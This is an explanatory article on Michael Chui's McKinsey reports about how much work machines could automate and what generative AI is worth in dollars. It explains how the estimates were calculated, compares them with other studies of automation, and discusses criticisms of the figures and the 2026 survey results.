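# Michael Chui's McKinsey research on automation and the economic impact of generative AI

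## Michael Chui and the McKinsey automation reports

Michael Chui is a researcher at the consulting firm McKinsey & Company and a co-author of its best-known reports on automation and artificial intelligence (AI). The reports estimate how many of people's work hours machines could take over, how quickly that might happen, how much it would add to economic growth, and how much companies could gain in dollars. People who quote the reports often confuse these estimates with one another.

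Chui's background is in computing. McKinsey's profile page *Michael Chui* lists a bachelor's degree from Stanford in symbolic systems, a programme that combines computer science with linguistics, philosophy and psychology. His master's degree, in computer science, and his doctorate, in computer science and cognitive science, are from Indiana University, where he wrote a dissertation on how people use web search engines. Before McKinsey he founded HoosierNet, a non-profit cooperative that offered internet access, and served as the first chief information officer of the city of Bloomington, Indiana. At McKinsey he has advised technology, media and telecoms companies and led research on big data, the internet of things, biotechnology, robotics and AI. He has no degree in economics, and the automation reports begin as a computer scientist might, by assessing what a machine can do as well as a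 person, before they consider wages and costs.

Chui was a principal at the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's economics research arm, in 2015, and then a partner there for years. He is now a senior fellow at QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI business, but many pages still call him a partner, including Trellis' *Michael Chui*, a short biography on a sustainability news site. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) lists the Institute's partners without him, although he was one of the report's seven authors.

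### The Institute and the firm

McKinsey set up the Institute in 1990 to provide what it calls a fact base for decisions by companies and policy makers. McKinsey's partners fund all of the Institute's work, and it takes no commissions or outside money. Its own directors and partners decide what it publishes, and anyone can read the results for free. The Institute is therefore independent of any single client or government, but not of McKinsey, whose partners also sell advice on adopting AI. It is fair to ask whether this affects its findings.

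*A Future That Works* (2017), one of the two most cited reports, was an Institute project that Chui led with James Manyika, then a director of the Institute, and Mehdi Miremadi, a McKinsey partner in Chicago. The Institute wrote the other, *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (2023), jointly with the firm's consulting practices. McKinsey's profile of Chui therefore lists the first under the Institute's name and the second under McKinsey & Company.

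The 2023 report combines two lines of work. One is the Institute's model of working hours, which goes back to the 2017 project. The other is a catalogue of business applications with a dollar value, and its 2018 forerunner drew partly on the experience of McKinsey Analytics, a consulting practice. The percentages of working time and the trillions of dollars therefore come from different methods, even where they appear on the same page.

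### The main reports

Chui's publication list runs to well over a hundred items. These are the ones that carry the automation and AI estimates:

- November 2015: Chui, Manyika and Miremadi (2015), in *Four fundamentals of workplace automation*, gave interim results for the United States, where they judged that existing technology could automate as much as 45 percent of paid activities.
- January 2017: the Institute published *A Future That Works*, with a web summary, McKinsey Global Institute's *Harnessing automation for a future that works*, and extended the estimate to the world's workforce, with scenarios for the pace of change and its effect on productivity.
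- December 2017 (November on Chui's profile): *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* took up the workers themselves, asking how many might have to change occupation and where new demand for labour would come from.
- April 2018: McKinsey Global Institute's *Notes from the AI frontier* put the potential value of deep learning, the family of techniques behind most modern AI, at $3.5 trillion to $5.8 trillion a year.
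- June 2023: McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* revised the estimates of hours and of dollars to take in generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code or other content.
- November 2025: Yee, Madgavkar, Chui and four others returned to the United States alone and estimated that existing technology could in theory automate about 57 percent of work hours.
- August 2026: Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, published the latest round of a survey of companies' AI use that McKinsey has run since 2017, with Chui as the third named author.

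Teams produced all of these, so none of the findings is Chui's alone. Unlike the other reports, which model what could happen, the survey records what managers and employees believe has happened in their own organisations. In the 2026 round, 80 percent of respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent said it had contributed at all to their organisation's operating profit.

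### A job as a bundle of activities

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published a widely read paper on how susceptible occupations were to computerisation. Chui and colleagues cited it among the leading views on the subject, but they analysed the activities that make up each occupation. "A focus on occupations is misleading", they wrote, because in the near or medium term machines would take over activities within occupations but very few entire occupations.

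Their usual example, which the 2017 report also uses, is the retail salesperson, who greets customers, answers questions about products, demonstrates how they work, cleans the work area and processes sales. These activities have little in common except that one person does them. A self-checkout till processes sales well but can't clean. It is therefore more useful to try to estimate how many of the salesperson's hours go to things a machine could do than to ask whether a machine could do the whole job.

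To cover the whole economy, the McKinsey team split some 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities, using a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. They then checked each activity against 18 human abilities, from sensing emotion to fine motor skills.

Labour economists such as David Autor of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also treat work as a set of tasks, some of which machines replace and some of which they make more valuable. Chui and his co-authors cited Autor's 2015 article on why there are still so many jobs. The usual example is the bank teller. Cash machines took over counting out notes, and tellers went on working with a different mix of duties. Chui and his colleagues expected something similar for mortgage-loan officers, who would spend less time on routine paperwork and more on exceptions and advising clients, and would process more loans.

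In the 2015 results, existing technology could fully automate fewer than 5 percent of occupations, but it could automate at least 30 percent of the activities in about 60 percent of occupations. Both high-paid and low-paid jobs include activities that machines could take over. The team judged that these activities fill more than 20 percent of a chief executive's time, such as reviewing status reports, but make up only a very small part of what landscapers and home health aides do.

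A weakness of the approach is that it treats activities as though a company could remove them from a job one at a time. If a machine can do 30 percent of each of ten people's work, seven people can't necessarily do the rest. The remaining activities may require all ten in different places or at the same hour, and someone has to give the machine work and check the results. Yee and colleagues partly accept this. They note that the earlier studies examined individual activities, and they look at entire workflows as well. They also argue that the gains depend on companies redesigning those workflows. The count of activities still has some use, but a percentage of hours can't be read as a percentage of jobs, as the McKinsey teams have said.

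### Four kinds of number

The 2023 report contains all four kinds of estimate, so its headline figures are a convenient way to tell them apart.

- Technical automation potential is the share of current working time that existing technology could in theory take over, whatever the cost and whether or not anyone does it: 60 to 70 percent.
- An adoption scenario is a modelled path of how much working time machines actually take over by a given year: half of it at some point between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045.
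- The productivity contribution is the number of percentage points that automation adds each year to growth in output per worker: 0.5 to 3.4 up to 2040, for all technologies together.
- Use-case value is the yearly benefit in dollars if organisations across the whole economy adopted a listed set of business applications: $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion for 63 applications of generative AI.

None of these can be converted directly into another. McKinsey estimated that the technology to automate well over half of all working time already existed in 2023, but in its midpoint scenario the world still takes 22 years to automate half. Companies have to turn a laboratory capability into a working product, the product has to cost less than the worker, and then it has to spread. The "60 to 70 percent" figure leaves out these steps, so it is not a forecast.

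The growth estimate of 0.5 to 3.4 points covers all automation technologies, including robots and ordinary software. Generative AI accounts for only 0.1 to 0.6 points of it, so citing 3.4 points as the effect of generative AI overstates McKinsey's upper estimate for it more than fivefold.

The dollar figures are the least reliable guide because they measure different things. In 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute wrote that the activities open to automation worldwide amounted to almost $15 trillion in wages. That figure is the technical potential valued at what employers pay for those hours, not an estimate of anyone's gain. The $2.9 trillion a year that Yee and colleagues give for the United States by 2030 depends on a midpoint adoption scenario, so it already assumes a speed of adoption. The 2018 value for deep learning has no date, and the McKinsey Global Institute said that its figures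 "are not forecasts for a particular period".

### Chui's outlook on work

In public, Chui has mostly argued against alarm about jobs, without promising an easy transition. His profile lists a CNBC interview from January 2017 headlined "Robots will take jobs, but not as fast as some fear", and a Bloomberg interview from that December whose headline calls predictions of a robot jobs apocalypse overblown. Editors write headlines, but these two are close to what the reports argue. In November 2023 he talked to Brent Orrell, who hosts a podcast on work for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. The notes to AEI's *Michael Chui on Generative AI* (2023) summarize the McKinsey position, in the podcast's own wording, as a warning of "shockwaves through the labor market" followed by a wealthier and healthier world.

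In a 2015 article, Chui, Manyika and Miremadi reported that only 4 percent of work activities in the US economy require median human creativity, and only 29 percent require a median human ability to sense emotion. They said this might be taken as evidence of "the impoverished nature of our work lives", but they preferred to see room for improvement. If machines took over routine activities, financial advisers could spend more time understanding their clients, and interior designers could develop ideas instead of taking measurements. They were hoping employers would use the freed hours this way, but the activity data can't show whether they would. They also acknowledged job losses and inequality as harms that governments and companies would have to reduce.

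McKinsey's optimism about automation reflects a worry about too few workers. Populations are ageing, and McKinsey calculated that growth in the number of workers worldwide fell from 2.5 percent a year in 1972–82 to 0.8 percent in 2012–22. For living standards to keep rising, each worker has to produce more, and on this view economies need both machines and people. In its 2017 report, the Institute offered reassurance about jobs by noting that developed countries moved most of their farm workers into other work during the twentieth century without lasting mass unemployment. It added that it could not "definitively say whether things will be different this time".

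The growth figures depend on whether workers displaced by automation find new jobs. The 2017 estimate assumes that they do, and the 2023 estimate holds only if they move to activities at least as productive as their work in 2022. Because the model assumes this, it can't be evidence that displaced workers will find new jobs. The case for expecting them to is historical, and the productivity numbers shouldn't persuade a reader who thinks AI differs in kind from earlier technologies such as the tractor.

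Chui's later reports take the same view, with some changes in tone. The 2023 team warned that generative AI could prove more destabilising than earlier technologies because so much work depends on language. Yee and colleagues stress that employers use more than 70 percent of today's skills both in work that machines could do and in work that they couldn't, and that their 57 percent figure is not a forecast of job losses. Managers have since become more pessimistic. In the 2026 survey, 39 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce in the coming year, up from 32 percent in 2025. But Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share who had predicted cuts in 2025 was about double the share who reported a year later that cuts had happened. At least over that one year, this fits Chui's view that the change comes more slowly than people fear.

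## The share of working time that machines could take over

In January 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that existing technology could automate about half of the time that people around the world spend on paid work. Its figure for the United States was 46 percent. Both are estimates of technical automation potential, so they don't account for cost. The institute counted technology as existing if someone had demonstrated it, even if only in a laboratory. The estimates cover only jobs that existed at the time, not new work that people might take up later.

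### How the 2017 calculation works

The team took the roughly 2,000 activities that make up the economy's occupations and scored each one on 18 capabilities. A score of 0 means the activity doesn't need the capability. A score of 1 means it needs less than the median human level, 2 the median level, and 3 the level of the top quarter of people. The capabilities include sensory perception, retrieving information, recognising patterns, creativity, understanding language, sensing emotion, dexterity and moving around.

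That makes 36,000 scores, too many to set one at a time. The team wrote an algorithm that assigned scores based on keywords in each activity's title, and then corrected the results by hand. They also scored existing technology on each capability, using the same scale.

An activity counts as automatable if technology has reached the level that the activity requires in all 18 capabilities. The technical automation potential is the share of working hours that people spend on automatable activities.

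In an invented example, replying to customers whose parcels are late requires a score of 2 each for retrieving information, understanding language and producing language, 1 for sensing emotion, and 0 for everything else. Technology scores 3 for retrieving information, 2 for producing language, 1 for sensing emotion and 1 for understanding language. It meets three of the four requirements but falls one point short on understanding language, so none of the time spent on these replies counts as automatable. If experts later raise that score to 2, all of it counts. For a clerk who spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on such replies, the change adds 25 percentage points to the automatable share of working time.

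The last step is to weight the activities by time. The Institute published US results for seven types of activity, from which anyone can rebuild the national figure:

| Type of activity | Share of US working time | Automatable share of that time | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing and developing people | 7% | 9% | 0.6 |
| Applying expertise | 14% | 18% | 2.5 |
| Dealing with customers and other stakeholders | 16% | 20% | 3.2 |
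| Physical work in unpredictable settings | 12% | 26% | 3.1 |
| Collecting data | 17% | 64% | 10.9 |
| Processing data | 16% | 69% | 11.0 |
| Physical work in predictable settings | 18% | 81% | 14.6 |
| All activities | 100% | | about 46 |

Nearly four fifths of the working time that machines could take over is spent collecting data, processing data and doing predictable physical work, such as packing on a production line. Managing people and applying expertise together contribute only about 3 percentage points to the total. In 2017, the work that looked safest from automation was mostly done by managers and professionals.

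### Why half the hours isn't half the jobs

The 46 percent is compatible with the finding that technology could fully automate fewer than 5 percent of occupations. If an economy had ten jobs of 40 hours a week each, and machines could do 20 hours of every job, the technical automation potential would be 50 percent, but machines could not fully take over any job.

Full automation is rare because all of an occupation's activities must be automatable. If an occupation has ten activities, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of being automatable, the chance that all ten are is one in 1,024, or about 0.1 percent. The true share is higher, though still small, because activities of the same kind tend to occur in the same job, so the chances aren't independent. For example, sewing-machine operators do mostly predictable physical work, and the Institute put that occupation at the fully automatable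 end of its range.

### Why other researchers got 47 percent and 9 percent

Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US jobs are at high risk. They counted whole jobs, while McKinsey's 46 percent is a share of working hours, but the figures are so close that people often treat them as the same finding. Lippolis (2019), in *Making Sense of Predictions About New Technologies and Jobs in Developing Countries*, a background paper for an Oxford University commission on technology and development, describes Frey and Osborne's method. They asked experts at an engineering workshop in Oxford whether it was technically feasible to automate various occupations, and used the answers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a machine-learning algorithm on those 70 to relate the labels to three things that were difficult for machines: perceiving and handling objects, creative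 thinking, and social intelligence. They applied the trained algorithm to all 702 occupations in their data.

The algorithm gave each occupation a probability of automation, and Frey and Osborne called anything above 70 percent high risk. High-risk occupations employed 47 percent of US workers. Frey and Osborne were estimating what would be technically feasible over the next decade or two, not predicting that 47 percent of jobs would disappear.

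In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn published a much lower estimate in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They objected that Frey and Osborne had assigned the same risk to everyone with the same job title, so they used an international survey of adult skills in which workers reported what they did at work. Frey and Osborne had given retail salespeople a 92 percent probability of automation, but only 4 percent of US retail salespeople in the survey did neither group work nor face-to-face work. Arntz and her co-authors estimated the risk worker by worker and found that about 9 percent of jobs had a probability of automation above 70 percent, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies.

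The 9 percent and McKinsey's 46 percent measure different things, so the first doesn't correct the second. A job in which machines could do half the work adds half its hours to McKinsey's total, but may well add nothing to a count of jobs at high risk. Arntz and her co-authors also estimated their model from Frey and Osborne's occupation-level risks, so their results depend on judgements from the same workshop. The gap between 47 and 9 percent comes mostly from looking at workers instead of job titles, and from a cut-off that many jobs fall just short of. Arntz's team and McKinsey's agree on the main point, that jobs with the same title involve very different work.

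### Why the estimate rose in 2023

By June 2023 the McKinsey team had raised its global estimate of the working time that machines could take over from about half to between 60 and 70 percent. Jobs had changed little in six years, but experts now rated the technology as more capable, especially at understanding and using language.

A few new ratings could move the total so far because of the rule that technology must meet every requirement. Activities that account for about a quarter of all working time require an understanding of natural language. Many of them, like the parcel replies, had been failing on that requirement, and when the language scores rose they passed all at once. The automatable share of time spent applying expertise went from 24.5 to 58.5 percent, and the share of time spent managing from 15.5 to 49 percent. Physical work barely moved. (The starting values are higher than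 the 18 and 9 percent in the US table because they come from a different set of estimates, so it isn't safe to join the two series.)

Weighted by the US time shares from 2017, the jumps in expertise and managing would add about 7 points to the total (0.14 × 34 + 0.07 × 33.5). This estimate is rough because it applies US shares to global changes, but it suggests that the rest of the rise came from other office work, such as dealing with customers and handling data.

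The team also asked when technology would reach human levels on each capability, and compared the answers with those from 2017. In 2017 the earliest date given for median human performance in understanding language was 2027, but in 2023 the experts judged that technology had already reached that level. They expected generative AI to reach the median human level across its capabilities by the end of the decade, and to compete with the top quarter of people before 2040.

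For reasoning, those dates already look too late. By the end of 2026 AI systems had settled mathematical problems that specialists had left open for decades, which few people in the top quarter for logical reasoning could do. They also often completed programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. So the experts were too cautious about language in 2017 and, after correcting themselves once, too cautious about reasoning in 2023.

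An activity can't be automated until technology has every capability it requires, so progress in mathematics doesn't mean that nearly all working time is now automatable. A nurse's or an electrician's work may require reasoning, dexterity and the ability to move around a cluttered room, and a better theorem-prover helps only with the reasoning. The scale also stops at 3, so once technology scores 3 on logical reasoning, further progress in mathematics adds nothing to the total.

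### The 2025 estimate for the United States

The 57 percent of US work hours in Yee and colleagues' 2025 estimate includes nonphysical work, which they attribute to "agents", and physical work, which they attribute to "robots". They use both words broadly. Their "agents" include any machine that automates nonphysical work, whether or not it uses AI, while AI researchers usually reserve the word for a system that is built on a large general-purpose model and carries out a multistep process.

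McKinsey's 2025 estimate of 57 percent is lower than its 2023 estimate of 60 to 70 percent partly because the 2023 figure is for the world and the 2025 figure is for the United States, which was already below the world average in 2017. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that McKinsey had lowered its opinion of the technology. But geography can't fully explain the difference, because McKinsey's 2023 research put US workers at every level of education between 57 and 64 percent, and the new estimate is at the very bottom of that range.

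Technology did not become less capable between 2023 and 2025, so the remaining gap most likely comes from differences in how the two teams rated the technology, described the activities, or chose which hours to include. The 2025 estimate covers only paid, productive hours. The closest comparison over time is between the US figures, 46 percent in 2017 and 57 percent in 2025, but the difference between them combines progress in technology with changes in method, so they don't show a reliable trend.

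Yee and colleagues also built an index of how exposed different skills are to automation over the next five years. It ranks digital and information-processing skills as potentially the most affected, and skills in assisting and caring for people as the least. This fits the 2023 revision, in which office work accounted for most of the rise. They note that their estimate reflects the technology available at the time, and after another year of progress in AI, new ratings would probably give a higher figure.

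### Whether the scores can be trusted

All these estimates depend on judgement. The database of US jobs is public, but outsiders don't have the full set of activity scores or the experts' individual ratings, so they can't rerun McKinsey's calculation or see how much the experts disagreed.

Lippolis makes the same complaint about Frey and Osborne, who said little about who their experts were, how they made their decisions or how much they differed. Lippolis contrasts them with the economist Alan Blinder, who in 2009 scored US occupations by how easily companies could move the work abroad. Blinder set out his ground rules and compared his ranking with three others. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, his ranking scored 0.16 against an objective index, 0.38 against the ranking of an experienced human resources professional and 0.6 against that of a team at Harvard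 Business School. So even a careful scorer can produce a ranking that others only partly share. McKinsey could run a similar test by giving a sample of activities to a second team and publishing how often the two teams agreed.

Random errors in McKinsey's method should cancel out across 2,000 activities, but errors that all point the same way will not. Lippolis points out that if the experts in Frey and Osborne's study tended to think that jobs they knew at first hand were hard to automate, an algorithm trained on their answers would spread that bias across the whole economy. Keywords carry a similar risk. If McKinsey's algorithm assigns too high a social requirement to every title containing the word "advise", all of those activities are wrong in the same direction. Corrections by hand will catch some of these mistakes, but nobody outside McKinsey can tell how many.

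One clear advantage of McKinsey's approach is that it scores activities separately, so a job can count as partly automatable, although each activity is still rated as either automatable or not. Frey and Osborne's experts had to label each whole job that way, so a job that machines could nearly do got the same label as one they could hardly do at all. McKinsey's scores are probably more reliable for ranking kinds of work than for estimating the total. Experts are unlikely to have rated the data processing of 2017 as less automatable than managing people, but a different panel could plausibly have arrived at a total of 40 or 55 percent instead of 46.

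Rating capabilities one at a time can also overstate what existing machines can do. If one system recognises objects well, another grips them well and a third follows spoken instructions, an activity that needs all three counts as automatable even if no existing machine can perform it. Combining the systems into a working product can take years of engineering. McKinsey answers that technical potential covers what engineers could build by adapting demonstrated technology, and that its adoption scenarios allow time to build it. This is consistent, but it makes "existing technology could automate" a weaker claim than it sounds. Since 2023 the objection has become weaker for office work, because a single general-purpose model can now read, write, search and plan. It still applies to physical work, where perception, movement and dexterity have to work together in real time.

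The same rule can make the estimate too low. A machine doesn't always need the human ability that a job description implies. A dishwasher cleans plates without a person's dexterity because engineers redesigned the task to suit the machine. If companies similarly reorganise work around AI, they could automate activities that fail McKinsey's test. It isn't clear which error is larger.

### American job descriptions in poorer countries

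The activities come from a database of US jobs, and in 2017 the Institute used them to estimate automation potential in dozens of other countries. It adjusted for each country's mix of occupations and industries, and estimated that machines could take over slightly more than half of working time in China and India. But it had no equivalent description of what a shopkeeper or a farm worker in India does. A US farm worker may spend much of the week operating machinery, while a smallholder with the same occupation code plants by hand, repairs tools, looks after animals and sells at a market. The estimates could be too high or too low, because some of the smallholder's work is simple and repetitive and some takes place in very unpredictable settings.

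Arntz and her co-authors show that this matters even among richer countries. Their survey recorded what workers in each country said they did, and the share of jobs at high risk of automation ranged from 6 percent in South Korea to 12 percent in Austria. They attribute part of the variation to how employers organise the workplace, which an estimate built from US job descriptions would miss.

Lippolis concludes more broadly that studies like McKinsey's at best need very complex models that yield very uncertain estimates, and that further attempts to quantify exposure to automation "hold little promise" for developing countries. Lippolis recommends studying how technology affects a country's whole economy, politics and society instead. That seems right for a finance ministry in a poor country, where the fate of export manufacturing may matter more than the share of working hours that could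 be automated. It is a less persuasive reason to discard the US figures, which are at least based on US job descriptions. Yee and colleagues made their own estimate only for the United States and suggested only that many of the patterns apply to "other advanced economies", a more modest claim than the Institute made in 2017.

### How such numbers shape the debate

Morgan (2019), in *Will we work in twenty-first century capitalism?*, objects to how forecasts of automation present the future, a problem that better data wouldn't fix. The article names the McKinsey Global Institute, the World Economic Forum, Deloitte and others among the consultancies and think tanks that have dominated writing about a "fourth industrial revolution". Morgan accepts that none of them set out to defend the idea that technology determines the future, but argues that precise numbers make the forecasts seem authoritative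 and that readers come away with the message that "the future is coming, so you better get used to it". Workers then feel responsible for adapting, and there seems to be less need for society as a whole to prepare. Morgan argues that what happens depends instead on investment, ownership, laws and what people are willing to accept.

McKinsey's teams can reply that they don't present technical potential as a forecast. But Yee and colleagues also write, without qualification, that work in the future "will be a partnership between people, agents, and robots", which is the kind of sentence Morgan has in mind. An estimate of what machines could do can't establish that, because it is equally compatible with a shorter working week or a law that keeps people in certain roles.

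The criticism, though, concerns the effect of publishing figures such as 46 or 57 percent. A claim can influence people whether or not it is true, so the criticism is no reason to think either figure too high or too low. Not publishing them would also have a drawback, because a government that wanted to prepare its workforce, as Morgan would like, would need some idea of which kinds of work machines could do. A ranking of activities provides that even if the total is uncertain.

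## The trillions of dollars attached to generative AI

A use case is one application of AI to one business problem, such as answering customers' questions or drafting software code from plain-language instructions. Use-case value is the yearly dollar benefit if a listed set of these applications spread across the whole economy. McKinsey starts its estimates of this value with what companies spend, not with how workers use their time.

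### From a customer-service budget to $4.4 trillion

For each industry, the 2023 team multiplied total revenue by the share that companies spend on a particular business function, then by the part of that spending that generative AI could affect, and then by the saving they expected on that part. They added up the results for 63 applications to get McKinsey's estimate of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year.

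Suppose an industry takes in $1 trillion a year and spends 5 percent of it, or $50 billion, on customer service. If AI can affect 40 percent of that spending, or $20 billion, and saves 30 percent of the affected amount, this use of AI is worth $6 billion a year in that industry.

Company accounts are decent evidence for revenue and spending, but the last two factors depend on expert judgement, and small disagreements about them multiply. An expert who chose 50 and 40 percent instead of 40 and 30 would get $10 billion.

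Some marketing and sales applications are meant to bring in revenue, so McKinsey recast the extra revenue as saved spending. If AI lets a company win the same customers with $90 million of advertising instead of $100 million, McKinsey values the application at $10 million, however much the company might have earned by spending the full $100 million. This choice is cautious because much of one company's extra revenue comes from its competitors, and adding up every company's hoped-for sales would count the same customers several times.

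About three quarters of the value is in customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development. These are business functions, each with many applications, although *Generative A.I. could add $4.4 trillion to the global economy* (Gordon and Murray, 2023), Fortune's report on the launch, calls them "4 use cases" in its headline. McKinsey describes its figures as directional. They support the claim that customer service offers larger savings than most other functions more strongly than they support any particular total.

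### How the totals fit together

The 2023 report also gives larger totals, which include the $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion:

| Yearly value | Low ($ trillion) | High ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 63 applications of generative AI | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Wider gains in worker productivity from generative AI (by subtraction) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| All generative AI | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Older AI and analytics | 11.0 | 17.7 |
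| All AI and analytics | 17.1 | 25.6 |

The wider gains come from workers using generative AI for tasks outside the 63 applications. These gains add $3.5 trillion to both the low and high estimates, so the width of the published range for all generative AI reflects only uncertainty about the 63 applications. That is odd, because a general gain across office work is surely harder to estimate than a saving in a call centre.

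McKinsey's estimate that the 63 generative AI applications add 15 to 40 percent to the value of older AI seems to span a wider range than necessary. The 15 percent comes from dividing the low figure for generative AI by the high figure for older AI, and the 40 percent comes from dividing the high figure for generative AI by the low figure for older AI. Dividing low by low and high by high gives about 25 percent in both cases.

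About two thirds of the $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion total comes from older AI and analytics. McKinsey's figure for generative AI alone is $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a prominent sceptic of large forecasts for AI, confuses the two in the version of *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) published in the journal Economic Policy. He cites the McKinsey Global Institute for the view that generative AI could add the whole total to the global economy, which overstates McKinsey's figure about threefold. The mistake makes McKinsey's forecast look more extravagant than it was, but it doesn't affect his own estimate of at most a 0.66 percent productivity gain over ten years, which he builds from other researchers' data.

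*A new look at the economics of AI*, Walsh's article for MIT's business school about the paper, compounds the error by presenting the same range as an annual increase in global GDP. The Taipei Times (2023) put $4.4 trillion at about 4.4 percent of world output, which implies a world output of roughly $100 trillion. On Walsh's reading, McKinsey would have predicted growth of 17 to 26 percent a year.

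### Neither GDP nor profit

McKinsey is partly responsible for this confusion. Its summary of the report, which the World Economic Forum (2023) republished, compares the $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion with the GDP of the United Kingdom, then about $3.1 trillion. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it also makes the estimate look like a forecast of GDP. The estimate is not for a particular year, and it is based on the assumption that every organisation has adopted every application that suits it.

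Jeans (2023) wrote in *McKinsey releases special report on generative AI* that McKinsey's predictions "broadly correlate" with those of Goldman Sachs, which expected AI to raise global GDP by 7 percent, and the accounting firm PwC, which expected it to contribute $15.7 trillion by 2030. But only the Goldman Sachs and PwC figures are forecasts of output, so the three estimates don't necessarily agree just because they all run to trillions of dollars.

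Saving money doesn't by itself increase output. If an insurer spends $10 million less on its call centre, the economy produces more only if the people who used to answer the phones produce something else. If they stay unemployed, the insurer gains $10 million and they lose their wages. The dollar value therefore becomes growth only under the redeployment assumption, which is that displaced workers find other work at today's level of productivity.

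A month after the launch, Chui and Yee (2023), in *AI could increase corporate profits by $4.4 trillion a year*, described the $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion differently, as value equivalent to "global corporate profits". The article, which McKinsey's website credits to the business magazine Fast Company, also puts the gain for retailers and makers of packaged consumer goods at $400 billion to $660 billion a year in operating profits.

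Describing the savings as profits is hard to defend. If one supermarket chain cuts its costs, it can keep the difference. If all of them do, some will lower their prices to win customers and the others will have to follow. Shoppers then get much of the benefit, which is real but doesn't appear in anyone's profits.

*AI Puts $4.7 Trillion at Stake*, published in September 2026 by the rival consultancy Bain, makes this distinction. It estimates that companies will keep $1.1 trillion of AI's productivity gains as new profits, and expects customers to receive many of the benefits as cheaper or better products. The $4.7 trillion is a shift in profits over the next decade, so its closeness to McKinsey's $4.4 trillion is a coincidence. The two firms measured different things, and Bain also sells AI advice, but its $1.1 trillion is less than half of McKinsey's lower figure.

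McKinsey's calculation also doesn't subtract the costs of adoption, such as paying for the AI, connecting it to older computer systems and having people check its work, so the result is best read as a gross benefit. Those costs could remove a large part of it. Acemoglu, drawing on a study of computer vision, assumes that AI could profitably perform only 23 percent of the tasks exposed to it, because the costs would exceed the benefits for the rest.

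In McKinsey's 2026 survey, one in five respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Chui commented there that AI isn't "too cheap to meter" for software development and complex reasoning. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text, and he noted that the number of tokens used has risen faster than the price per token has fallen.

Other omissions make the estimate too low. McKinsey did not count entirely new products and services, and in June 2023 it could hardly have foreseen how companies would use coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. By 2026, 32 percent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with such tools.

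### McKinsey's interest in a large number

McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits when executives believe that AI is worth trillions. The Institute's rule against commissions and outside money means that no client paid for the result, but McKinsey's own conflict of interest remains.

McKinsey's conflict of interest is a reason to check the number, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong. To show bias in the estimate, a critic would have to find choices that consistently favour a high total, and these are mixed. Assuming full adoption and ignoring costs raise the estimate, while counting extra revenue as saved spending and leaving out new products lower it. The interest seems more visible in the presentation. Neither the comparison with the United Kingdom nor the word "profits" follows from the calculation, and both make the figure more attractive to a chief executive.

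Some of the doubts outsiders raised were general. On launch day, Tech Brew's *McKinsey report* (2023) advised taking such figures "with a grain of salt". Jeans quotes the economist David Autor as saying that generative AI was "not going to be as miraculous as people claim" and that "we are really, really in the early stage". But Jeans doesn't say where Autor made the remark or what he was responding to, so it isn't clear that Autor had McKinsey's figures in mind. In the quotation, Autor warns about hype but doesn't dispute any step of the calculation.

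It is also a poor guide to what Autor thinks now. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) consider futures ranging from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labour, and stress how hard it is to know which occupations will thrive.

James Manyika's doubts are more interesting, because he led the 2017 project with Chui before moving to Google. In Foreign Affairs (2023), he and the economist Michael Spence wrote that in the near term "such exuberant projections will likely outstrip reality", citing technological and organisational hurdles. Their objection is about timing. It doesn't contradict an undated estimate, but only because such an estimate doesn't specify when anyone will receive the money.

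### What companies report

If the applications are worth trillions, companies that adopt them should eventually see some effect on their profits, and McKinsey's surveys partly test this. For the 2026 round, published on 25 August, Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online between 4 May and 8 June. Thirty-six percent worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The team weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP.

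AI adoption is now widespread but often shallow. Eighty-nine percent of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. This figure is not directly comparable with the 20 percent that McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* gives for 2017, which covers only organisations using AI in a core part of the business or at scale.

The changes since 2025 are easier to interpret. The share of large organisations that had moved beyond experiments and pilots to scaling AI agents in at least one function rose from 27 to 40 percent, while the share among smaller ones stayed at 22 percent. Agents here are systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own.

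The share of respondents whose organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38 to 44 percent in a year, but the share who attributed any operating profit to AI stayed about the same, at 37 percent. The share who said that AI accounted for at least 5 percent of operating profit and had brought significant value was also unchanged, at only 6 percent.

The survey results by business function only partly match the 2023 estimate. Respondents most often reported lower costs from AI in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing. Of these, only service operations resembles one of the four functions where McKinsey had expected most of the value. The revenue gains match better, with marketing and sales first, followed by product development and software engineering. The survey covers all AI, not just generative AI, so older forms may explain the savings in manufacturing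 and supply chains.

The 37 percent figure is consistent with 80 percent of respondents saying that AI had made them more productive. The productivity question went only to people who use AI in their own work, and a person can save an hour a day without the company earning more. The hour may go to tasks that bring in no money, the cost of the AI may cancel out the saving, or competition may force the company to pass the saving on to customers.

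Tinkoff and colleagues emphasise a different explanation, that most companies have added AI to existing workflows instead of redesigning them. Nearly three quarters of the most successful 6 percent said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. They may well be right, but McKinsey can also charge companies to fix this problem. The survey can't show whether redesign raised profits or whether companies already doing well could better afford it.

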